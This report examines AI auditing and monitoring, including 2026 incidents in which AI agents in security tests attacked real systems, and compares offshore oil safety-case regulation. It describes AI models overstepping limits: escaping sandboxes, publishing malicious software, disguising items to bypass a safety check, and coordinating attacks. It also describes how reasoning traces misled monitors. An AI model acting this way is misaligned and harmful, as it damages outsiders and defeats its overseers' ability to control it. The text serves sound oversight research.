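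Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a reconstruction of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. The reconstruction admitted to 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from 2 without the add-on, but never stated the aim behind them. With the add-on, the two sandbagging models from the British game described themselves as sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their answers. Similar models that did not sandbag made the same claim in 15.8 per cent of theirs, so one such answer is weak evidence of sandbagging, although the difference over many answers is informative.

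A developer can allow most of this access without giving away a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a remote interface that lets auditors run internal tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They note that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in this way. They also suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

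Based on the experiments, an auditor who can't get full access would do best to ask first for freedom to prompt the model in any format and permission to retrain it. Tools that read activations have helped auditors with some models and misled them about others, and good questioning has often worked as well or better. Probes are worth adding when the auditor needs to know whether a particular statement is a lie. Training records may be more useful than any of these when a fault depends on an unknown trigger.

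## Watching outcomes in live operation

Users will send a model inputs that its auditor never tried, however careful the audit was. Monitoring in live operation checks these real inputs, and far more of them than a test can include. If the shop's refund agent handles 100,000 conversations a day, the address fault that occurs once in 50,000 will happen about twice a day, while a test of 10,000 claims would probably never show it. A fast enough monitor can also stop an action before it does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or a review by a person.

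Watching outcomes helps only if harm leaves a visible sign and the overseer finds it in time to block the action or undo the harm. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to reply to customers, and a program checks that each address in a reply is the customer's own. If the program runs every night, the shop learns of a mistake within a day, but by then the wrong person has seen the address. Running the program before each reply goes out prevents this. A nightly check may be good enough for an overpaid refund, because the shop can ask for the money back.

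### Anthropic's test incidents

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were acting on the real internet for hours at a time, though not serving customers, so the incidents show how well a developer can detect harm done by agents at work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September, with a much longer analysis.

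In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret text on a machine in a fictional setting. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also included no limits on where to look. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

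| Model | Harm to outsiders | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied a company's user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database | The session timed out |
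| Unnamed research model | Broke into one company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

No monitor at Anthropic ended any of these runs. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. One outside check worked. The public repository where Mythos 5 had published its software automatically removed it within an hour.

Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic started its review two days later and identified the first three incidents the day after that, although the earliest dated from April and the evidence was already in the company's own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk tests, including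 in real time, but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But the search that selected the transcripts had missed a batch. Anthropic came across this batch in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. A more accurate detector would not have found that incident sooner, because nobody had given the detector those transcripts.

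Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The four incidents spanned seven runs, or one transcript in 69 million. By widening the search, Anthropic avoided its earlier mistake of leaving out a batch, but it had to find cases about 2,900 times rarer than in the first review. Among the flagged transcripts, only one in 1.3 million belonged to an incident. One person reading all the flagged transcripts, at five minutes each, would need over 400 working years. If the second scan had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would have produced about 9,200 false alarms alongside the seven real cases.

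False alarms also wear down the people who check them. In separate work on faulty training tasks, Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left the faulty tasks in use for longer.

Reading a random sample would have taken less work but would probably have missed all seven runs. A 1 per cent sample of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 1 per cent chance of including the one by Mythos 5.

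Searching everything removes the sampling problem, but it doesn't show how many incidents the scan missed. The scan found all four known incidents, which is only weak evidence that it misses few, because a scan that catches just 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The first scan also forwarded only transcripts with signs of internet access, so the result provides little evidence about harm that a model might do inside a closed network.

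### Monitors that read actions and monitors that read reasoning

Anthropic later ran several monitors on the records of the first three incidents to see which would have raised an alarm.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitor for agents that leave their test environment | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claude Code's "auto mode" check on each proposed action | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
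| Offline monitor that also reads the reasoning trace | Flags about 1% of actions; probably misses the incident | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Caught, because the model wrote about the harm |

The blocking monitor cancels a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it in response to these incidents, so its perfect score comes from cases it was designed to catch. The offline monitor reads records after the actions have run, so it can't prevent them.

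The offline monitor failed on the worst of the three incidents. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which would have made its actions harmless, and the monitor treated the claim as true. When the researchers deleted the reasoning trace but kept the same messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions, up from about 1 per cent.

Judging the actions alone would therefore have worked better for Mythos 5. Publishing malicious software in a public repository does the same damage whether or not the publisher thinks the repository is real, so the monitor didn't need the model's output about whether it was real. It would have needed evidence about the network from a source other than the model.

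The trace helped with the research model. Its actions looked like those of an ordinary hacking exercise, which is probably why auto mode blocked so few of them. The offline monitor caught it only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. An overseer who stopped reading traces would catch Mythos 5 but probably miss the research model. Running the monitor both with and without the trace, and investigating if either version raises an alarm, would cover both cases. This would cause more false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless runs, together they could flag up to 2 per cent.

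Anthropic's comparison covers only runs where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often the version without the trace would flag a legitimate exercise. Anthropic's standard filters against hacking flagged over 40 per cent of the turns in every incident, but they also flagged the instructions for the exercise, which makes them useless for supervising a hacking test.

Researchers at AISI reached a similar view of reasoning traces after Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during one of their own tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend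 that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model wrote in its trace that it thought it was in a simulation.

### What the model believed

The record of actions was enough to show that an attack was under way, but not why. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that account, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

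To check those beliefs, the researchers first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only 1 per cent of cases. It could recognise evidence of real systems, but interpreted it differently once it had a task to finish.

They then used resampling: they returned to a chosen point in the record, changed what the model saw there, and let it continue many times. When they added extra evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of traces acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the extra evidence. An explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from using its original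 route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminders of the task's limits had a similar weakness. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the most recent message, but only 40 per cent of the time three turns later.

The researchers also used interpretability tools that translate a model's activations into words. These tools indicated that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions where the trace described them as simulated. Such tools sometimes produce false details, and Anthropic treats this result as suggestive at most. Its researchers still disagreed about some of these questions, but the resampling gives good evidence that the doubts Mythos 5 expressed had little effect on what it did.

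Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When given further evidence that the company was real, it still took some action against it in 67 per cent of resampled cases, compared with 69 per cent before. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Both models attacked a real system, so a blocking monitor can treat them alike. But a developer who wants to correct them through training needs to know that Opus 4.7 misjudged its permission, while the other model carried on despite signs of danger.

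Resampling also showed that the one good outcome on record had given too favourable a picture. In July, Anthropic had cautiously taken the research model's stopping as a sign that newer models behave better. When the researchers restarted it from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, though it might have stopped later in the other runs.

### Why the audits gave no warning

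Anthropic's pre-release audits had not found signs of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that could not be solved within its limits and that contained both signs of being simulated and signs of being real.

The failure was fairly common under the right conditions. The AISI test deliberately gave the models internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once in 13 independent runs. The auditors' difficulty was choosing a situation that would produce it, as with the conditional faults described earlier.

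The audits also gave Anthropic no warning about a training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found this version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

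In a later experiment, researchers tested for biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the model continue. They scored it from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A version of the model trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. An outcome test could detect the difference once researchers knew what to test for.

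### Harm spread over many steps

Many safety controls check one action at a time. Suppose the refund agent needs a manager's approval for any refund above $150, and a customer demands $900. The agent could pay nine refunds of $100 without approval. Each payment complies with the rule, so only a monitor that adds them up would detect the evasion.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A safety check blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the item that had triggered the check. Each step could look acceptable, but the sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved. The model also wrote openly, in its reasoning and its comments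 to the user, that it was bypassing the check. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured such failures.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, since forgetting them had contributed to the failures.

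Letting the user resume matters because the longer a run is, the more likely a monitor is to interrupt it by mistake. The Mythos 5 run had about 1,880 actions. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would interrupt 85 per cent of harmless runs of that length at least once. To interrupt only 5 per cent of them, it could wrongly flag no more than one action in about 37,000.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out, so a monitor that looked only at results would not have flagged this. OpenAI restored limited access and had observed no serious evasion of the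 safeguards in the several weeks before its 20 July report.

Several agents can also each carry out part of a harmful plan. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. A monitor that followed one agent from start to finish would have seen only part of the plan.

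An overseer with a full record of an agent's actions can still miss harm if the reviewer understates it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI models to read the records. The LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes their estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of tokens. It also quotes a footnote about an agent that had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make the deception clear, and a second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The investigators found no specific evidence that either reviewer had understated it on purpose.

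### Delay and harm that cannot be undone

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted faster than the people responsible for them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were behind the attack. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. A weekly review of such agents could explain an attack afterwards, but would seldom come early enough to stop it.

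In the AISI test, a person outside the institute prevented the most serious harm. Across 122 runs with several models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer's refusal kept the code out because the project required a person to approve any change before it took effect, a safeguard AISI had not set up.

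AISI then paused its highest-risk security tests. It scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By October it had resumed most testing, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

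Some actions leave no time for correction. OpenAI's long-running model found an improvement for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to report the result only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

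## What offshore safety shows about goal-setting and prescriptive rules

Offshore oil and gas operations, like AI systems, can give good results for years before failing disastrously. Britain first regulated them with prescriptive rules, which state the equipment or procedure an operator must use. It then switched to goal-setting rules, which state the required safety result and let the operator choose the method. The United States relied mainly on prescriptive rules until 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. British regulators inspect much more than outcomes, so Britain's switch to goal-setting doesn't support judging AI systems by outcomes alone.

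### How each regime works

Suppose a regulator wants to prevent fires in a platform's pump room. Under prescriptive regulation, it requires a particular sprinkler, and an inspector checks that the operator has fitted it. Under goal-setting regulation, it requires the operator to reduce the risk of fire as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator works out how a fire could start, chooses its own combination of gas detectors, sprinklers and walls, and explains why these are enough. The inspector questions that explanation, then visits the platform to see whether the equipment does what the operator promised.

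Under the leading legal interpretation of "reasonably practicable", an operator must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk (Hopkins 2012, *Explaining "Safety Case"*). Courts often look to good industry practice to decide what that means in a particular case.

The operator sets out its explanation in a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (2011), the British regulations of 1992 required the operator to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system was adequate and that it had arrangements for auditing itself.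 It could not start work until the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted the case.

| | Prescriptive rules | Goal-setting rules with a safety case | Outcome-only monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method | The regulator | The operator | The operator |
| What the operator must show | That it follows the rules | Why its precautions are enough | Its results |
| What the inspector examines | Equipment and records | Design, management, reasoning and working equipment | Accidents, leaks and injuries |
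| When a fault can come to light | Before an accident, if a rule covers it | Before an accident, if the operator or inspector thinks of it | Once it affects the results |

A safety case therefore gives the regulator something close to outside-the-box access. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) shows how the HSE used it. Its assessors read and questioned operators' plans, so they could find problems without waiting for an accident. By March 1995, they had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before the HSE would accept their cases, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. In a limited sample, about 45 per cent of the problems concerned engineering, 40 per cent the analysis of hazards and risks, and 15 per cent management. In response, operators installed new equipment and improved the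 fire protection on escape routes.

Real regimes also mix the two approaches. Britain and Australia have both kept some prescriptive rules, as Wilkinson points out in a review of engineer Nancy Leveson's paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Such rules can state, for example, which incidents an operator must report. Hopkins adds that once an operator has named a technical standard in its safety case, the regulator can enforce that standard.

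### From the Sea Gem to Piper Alpha

Britain began drilling offshore with almost no safety law. In 1964, the minister responsible told companies to follow the Institute of Petroleum's code of safe practice, which had no legal force. In December 1965, the Sea Gem drilling rig sank and 13 people died. According to Paterson, the inquiry recommended binding rules but warned that the industry was so large and complex that generalisations could be dangerous.

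Parliament passed the necessary act in 1971, but officials didn't finish writing the regulations until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the largest North Sea fields were already producing oil. Britain had adopted goal-setting rules for workplaces on land in 1974, after a committee under Lord Robens found that the country had too much detailed safety law. The committee thought this encouraged people to see safety as the government's job. Offshore, the Department of Energy kept enforcing detailed rules while also licensing companies to drill, which gave it a possible conflict of interest.

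On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform used equipment that was still under maintenance, because the work permit system had failed to pass that information from one shift to the next. Gas escaped and exploded. The explosion disabled the fire controls, and two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil and gas through shared pipelines. The disaster killed 167 men.

Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that they had missed obvious deficiencies and called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". He also thought the rules encouraged companies to aim for compliance instead of studying their own risks, and dealt poorly with dangers that arise when several components interact. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy quotes his complaint that many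 rules "impose solutions rather than objectives".

Cullen's report appeared in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of its recommendations (Barrell, 1992). The HSE took over responsibility for offshore safety. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case, and an operator could be prosecuted for ignoring the procedures in its own case.

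### The American rules before and after Macondo

The American regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had a conflict of interest like the one in Britain's Department of Energy. The American agency promoted offshore drilling, policed its safety and collected the government's revenue from it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reports that companies still had to submit "reams of technical information" before they could drill.

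The agency had few people to check any of this. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) cites a December 2010 newspaper investigation that found 55 inspectors covering about 3,500 facilities in the Gulf. They worked from checklists and mostly examined hardware, but investigators were linking the Macondo blowout to poor decisions. Workers had misread important tests and missed warning signs, and barriers such as a final cement plug were missing. An inspector with a list of equipment would have had little chance of predicting these failures, although nobody knows whether better inspections would have prevented the blowout.

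A presidential commission recommended an approach similar to the safety case. Two industry associations backed the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times, but some companies later worried that it would delay new wells. The United States instead adopted some of the documents of a safety case regime without the regulator's scrutiny. It required offshore operators to have a safety management system that includes a hazard analysis, but Hopkins points out that they could start work without the regulator judging that analysis. The regulator's head said in 2012 that it would do "very few audits" because it wanted companies to manage themselves.

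### The evidence from British waters

The HSE's 1995 evaluation used 13 safety cases that estimated the risk of death before and after the operator's planned improvements. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or about 70 per cent. Both figures come from risk models rather than recorded deaths, and the second assumes that operators would carry out their plans. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, so the other ten together accounted for a reduction of only about half a death a year. The HSE also thought that other influences had probably contributed to the improvement, such as new technology and changes companies had made on their own after Piper Alpha.

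The evaluation included separate opinion surveys of 21 companies and 1,102 offshore workers. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Among the workers, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident about how companies were handling risks. However, more than one in five thought the HSE wrote the safety cases, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence that the system worked as intended.

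Leaks of oil and gas provide better evidence, because they can lead to explosions and happen often enough to count. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied leaks in British waters from 1995 to 2011, allowing for each installation's type, age, location and depth of water. Leaks fell by 3.2 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period. But adding the oil price to this model reduced the estimated fall to 0.8 per cent a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. A second model also showed no statistically significant trend once it included the oil price. Oil prices can affect safety in either direction, since low prices lead companies to cut costs and high prices encourage them to produce more.

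The data also begin after the 1992 regulations, so they can't show whether leaks were already falling. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, notes that the two more serious categories of leak both fell by at least half after 1992, while minor leaks showed no consistent trend. Minor leaks are the easiest to overlook, so better reporting could have hidden a fall in them.

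Disasters are too rare to settle the question. Hopkins quotes a calculation by Robin Pitblado, a risk expert at the company DNV. In eight years of the 1980s, two disasters in British and Norwegian waters (Piper Alpha and the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland rig) killed large numbers of people. At that rate, about six more would have followed in the next 25 years, and none did. But even if the risk had never changed, two disasters in those 33 years would both have fallen in the first eight about 6 per cent of the time. The comparison also starts with a disaster, which makes the earlier period look worse. By the 3/n rule, 25 years without a disaster rule out only a rate above about one every eight years.

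Because there were few major accidents to count, the European Commission used injury and death rates instead. These had halved in Britain, so it assumed that safety cases halve the risk of a major accident. Hopkins rejects this inference because companies with low injury rates have gone on to have major accidents.

### What inspectors found without a disaster

The HSE was concerned that ageing platforms were deteriorating, so it inspected about 100 of them and published its findings in 2007. Steinzor reports that more than half had plant in poor condition. The ventilation systems that should keep gas out of the crew's refuge in a fire or explosion failed to some degree in 64 per cent of the inspectors' tests. Paterson notes, however, that operators were controlling the platforms' structures and the main equipment containing oil and gas reasonably well.

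British waters had seen no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, so an overseer who counted only disasters would have had no reason for concern. The safety cases had not prevented the decay, which inspectors found by testing equipment the crew would need only in an emergency. Steinzor sees the findings as evidence that the regime was failing. Paterson thinks the fault lay in how companies and the regulator applied the regime, and argues that the regulator should look for risks that companies overlook when they worry about costs.

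Later official reviews were more favourable but relied heavily on opinion. In 2010, after Macondo, a government review concluded that the British regime was "fit for purpose". Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, reports surveys in which 20 of 21 company respondents, 12 of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards. The one company respondent who disagreed described the safety case as something "that few people read". All of these people worked within the regime, and we can't tell from their agreement how many accidents it prevented.

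### Comparing countries

Comparisons between countries do not consistently favor either approach. Steinzor gives figures for offshore drilling from an industry association, which relies on voluntary reports and does not audit them. The table combines three years of these figures, and "European waters" includes more than British waters.

| Offshore drilling, 2007–2009 | US waters | European waters |
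|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 113 million | 106 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| All recorded incidents per million hours | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Incidents leading to time off work, per million hours | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Incidents leading to restricted work, per million hours | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The difference between five deaths in American waters and one in the other location could be due to chance. If the risk per hour had been the same in both places, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance that at least five of the six deaths would occur in American waters.

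The injury figures depend partly on how companies treat injured workers. American workers took time off less often than European ones but were about twice as likely to be put on restricted duties. American companies may have given lighter work to people whom European companies would have sent home. The total rate of recorded incidents fell by about a third in both places between 2007 and 2009, so someone who looked only at Europe might have credited its regulations with a fall that also happened under American rules.

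Hopkins compares the United States with Norway, which essentially has a safety case regime, over the same three years. Fires, collisions, losses of well control and deaths were less common in Norway, but reported injuries were about twice as common. This fits the view that Norway controlled major hazards better, although the countries differ in many other ways.

Supporters and critics have both made stronger claims than this. OEDigital's *Safety case may be in store for US* quotes a statement that the death rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea. Leveson wrote that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who helped develop the British regime at the HSE, replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her.

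### What a safety case regime needs

Hopkins argues that safety cases work only as part of a larger system with five elements:

- Companies identify their major hazards and plan how to control them.
- Workers take part in writing the safety case, and inspectors consult their representatives.
- The company has to convince the regulator, who can reject the case.
- The regulator is competent, independent and well funded.
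- The law gives the operator a general duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

He thought the United States had at least the beginnings of the first two elements but lacked the others. He illustrated why the general duty matters with a dispute over BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in 2005 killed 15 people. In 2009, the American workplace regulator proposed further fines of $87 million, partly because old relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommendation. That argument would have helped BP much less under a general duty, because the company would have been judged on whether it had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

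Competent regulators have to understand how accidents happen and argue as equals with a company's risk managers, so Hopkins says governments must pay them much more than ordinary inspectors. Regulators also have to visit the site and check that the controls described in the safety case exist and work. Otherwise the company may file the safety case and ignore it.

The crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan in 2006 shows what can happen when nobody outside an organisation challenges its safety case. According to Hopkins, the air force's safety case for the aircraft failed to identify the hazards that led to the crash. No external regulator examined it, and officials approved it at an internal "customer acceptance conference". The official review of the accident, published in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and accused those responsible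 of "incompetence, complacency and cynicism".

Leveson warns that people who argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them. Wilkinson agrees, and says this is why the British and Australian regimes rely so heavily on the regulator to challenge safety cases. He also thinks Leveson relies too much on the Nimrod safety case, which he considers a seriously flawed model. Nobody outside the air force challenged that case, so it is weak evidence against regimes that require an outside challenge. But it suggests that a safety case deserves little trust on its own.

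Prescriptive regimes produce empty paperwork too. Steinzor notes that BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico discussed the effects of oil on walruses, which don't live there, and listed a dead consultant among the experts to contact.

### Objections to copying the British system

Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed bringing safety cases to the United States. One of her main objections is that only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in some circumstances, a worker representative can read a complete British safety case, so academics and campaign groups can't check it. American environmental permits, by contrast, are public. Hopkins and Paterson do not answer this objection in their defences of the system. British operators do have to give safety representatives a summary, and a regulator could in principle publish cases with the trade secrets removed.

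Steinzor also thinks the British system tolerates too much risk. HSE guidance treated a one-in-1,000 annual risk of death for each worker as the most anyone should accept. On a platform with a crew of 200, that would mean an average of one death every five years. However, operators must reduce the risk below this ceiling wherever reasonably practicable.

She also objects to the value placed on a life. In her account, the guidance limits spending to £1 million per life saved, far less than American agencies use. But she says the HSE generally multiplied this value by six to decide how much a company should spend, which weakens the comparison. Hopkins, who shares her distrust of putting a price on lives, says the regulator has since moved away from such calculations and relies more on good industry practice.

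She finds the documents too remote from the work. A typical case for a medium-sized platform runs 390 to 610 pages, and companies often need consultants for the calculations. The HSE had similar concerns. In 2005, it tried to involve workers more and told companies to save the most elaborate calculations for complex, high risks.

Steinzor doubts that the American regulator could ever get enough staff to run a safety-case regime. Hopkins agrees that the regime would fail without them, so the two differ mainly over whether the United States would pay for them. Paterson replies that detailed rules burden the regulator even more, because it would have to know enough about every kind of platform to write the rules and then keep up with new technology. Wilkinson adds that prescriptive rules work best when equipment is uniform, as in the American navy's fleet of nuclear submarines.

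BP is Steinzor's most awkward example for supporters of safety cases, because it had operated under them in the North Sea for years before the Macondo blowout. If writing safety cases gives a company a lasting safety culture, BP should have taken that culture to the Gulf. Its failure suggests that companies may not keep the habit where no regulator enforces it, which supports Hopkins's conditions as much as Steinzor's doubts. Steinzor would prefer to require the best available failsafe equipment, publish companies' compliance documents and impose heavy civil and criminal liability.

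### Safety cases and auditors for AI

AI companies have begun to adopt parts of this system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. As with an oil platform, the safety argument comes before the system goes into use, and it can draw on evidence about the model's design, training and containment as well as its test results.

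But OpenAI imposes this requirement on itself. The requirement gives outsiders no right to read or reject a safety case, so they can inspect only what OpenAI publishes or agrees to show. The company has the expertise to write a good case but could still miss its own mistakes. The Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, which went unnoticed because no independent regulator examined it.

Outside auditors could provide some of the missing scrutiny. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement follows voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

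An auditor of internal controls could check whether a company ran the tests its own procedures require, who saw the results and whether anyone acted on them. This outside-the-box access would be more than most outside assessors have now, since Brundage and colleagues found that they rely mainly on public information and products. Whether the auditor could also question an unreleased model, retrain it or examine its internals would depend on what each company agreed to. The HSE could keep a platform from operating until it was satisfied, but the reported timetable does not require an auditor's approval before a company releases a model.

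## Industries that relied on measured outcomes

Offshore regulators examine an operator's plans because major accidents are too rare to judge safety by counting them. When a harm is common and easy to measure, a government can instead set a limit on it and let companies decide how to meet it. Legal scholars call this performance-based regulation. It is closer to outcome-only monitoring than a safety case is, and it has had one clear success and several failures that lasted for years.

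### When rules can rest on results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, say the choice of rule depends on whether the regulator can cheaply and accurately measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it. They say it also depends on whether most of the companies work in similar ways and use technology that changes slowly.

| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
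|---|---|---|
| Harm is cheap to measure | Performance-based or prescriptive rules | Performance-based rules |
| Harm is hard to measure | Prescriptive rules | Management-based rules |

Management-based rules require a company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, as a safety case does. American meat inspection shows why a regulator might need such rules. Inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, which detect microbes poorly. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to list the hazards at each stage of processing and identify the points where the company could control those hazards. The company sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keeps records that inspectors can check.

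The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee of the US National Academies, discusses what a regulator needs before it can rely on measured results. Its main requirements are:

- The measure captures the outcome the regulator cares about.
- The regulator knows how the measured result contributes to the final harm.
- Someone can measure the result in practice, through observation, a realistic test or a sound model.
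- The regulator can verify the data, especially if the company collects them.

The committee also warns of the "streetlight effect", named after the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. A regulator may similarly choose a measure because it is easy to collect, even if it has little to do with the harm.

A measure can also be accurate but too narrow. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes early American airbags, which had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. The airbags saved many people but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes medicine bottles that had to be hard for children to open. Many adults also had trouble opening them and left them open, which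 increased the risk of poisoning.

Legal liability is the purest outcome rule, under which a company pays if it causes harm. It needs no routine inspection, and a catastrophe is hard to hide. But the Transportation Research Board points out that a disaster can cost more than the company can pay, and managers may discount a loss that will probably come after they have left.

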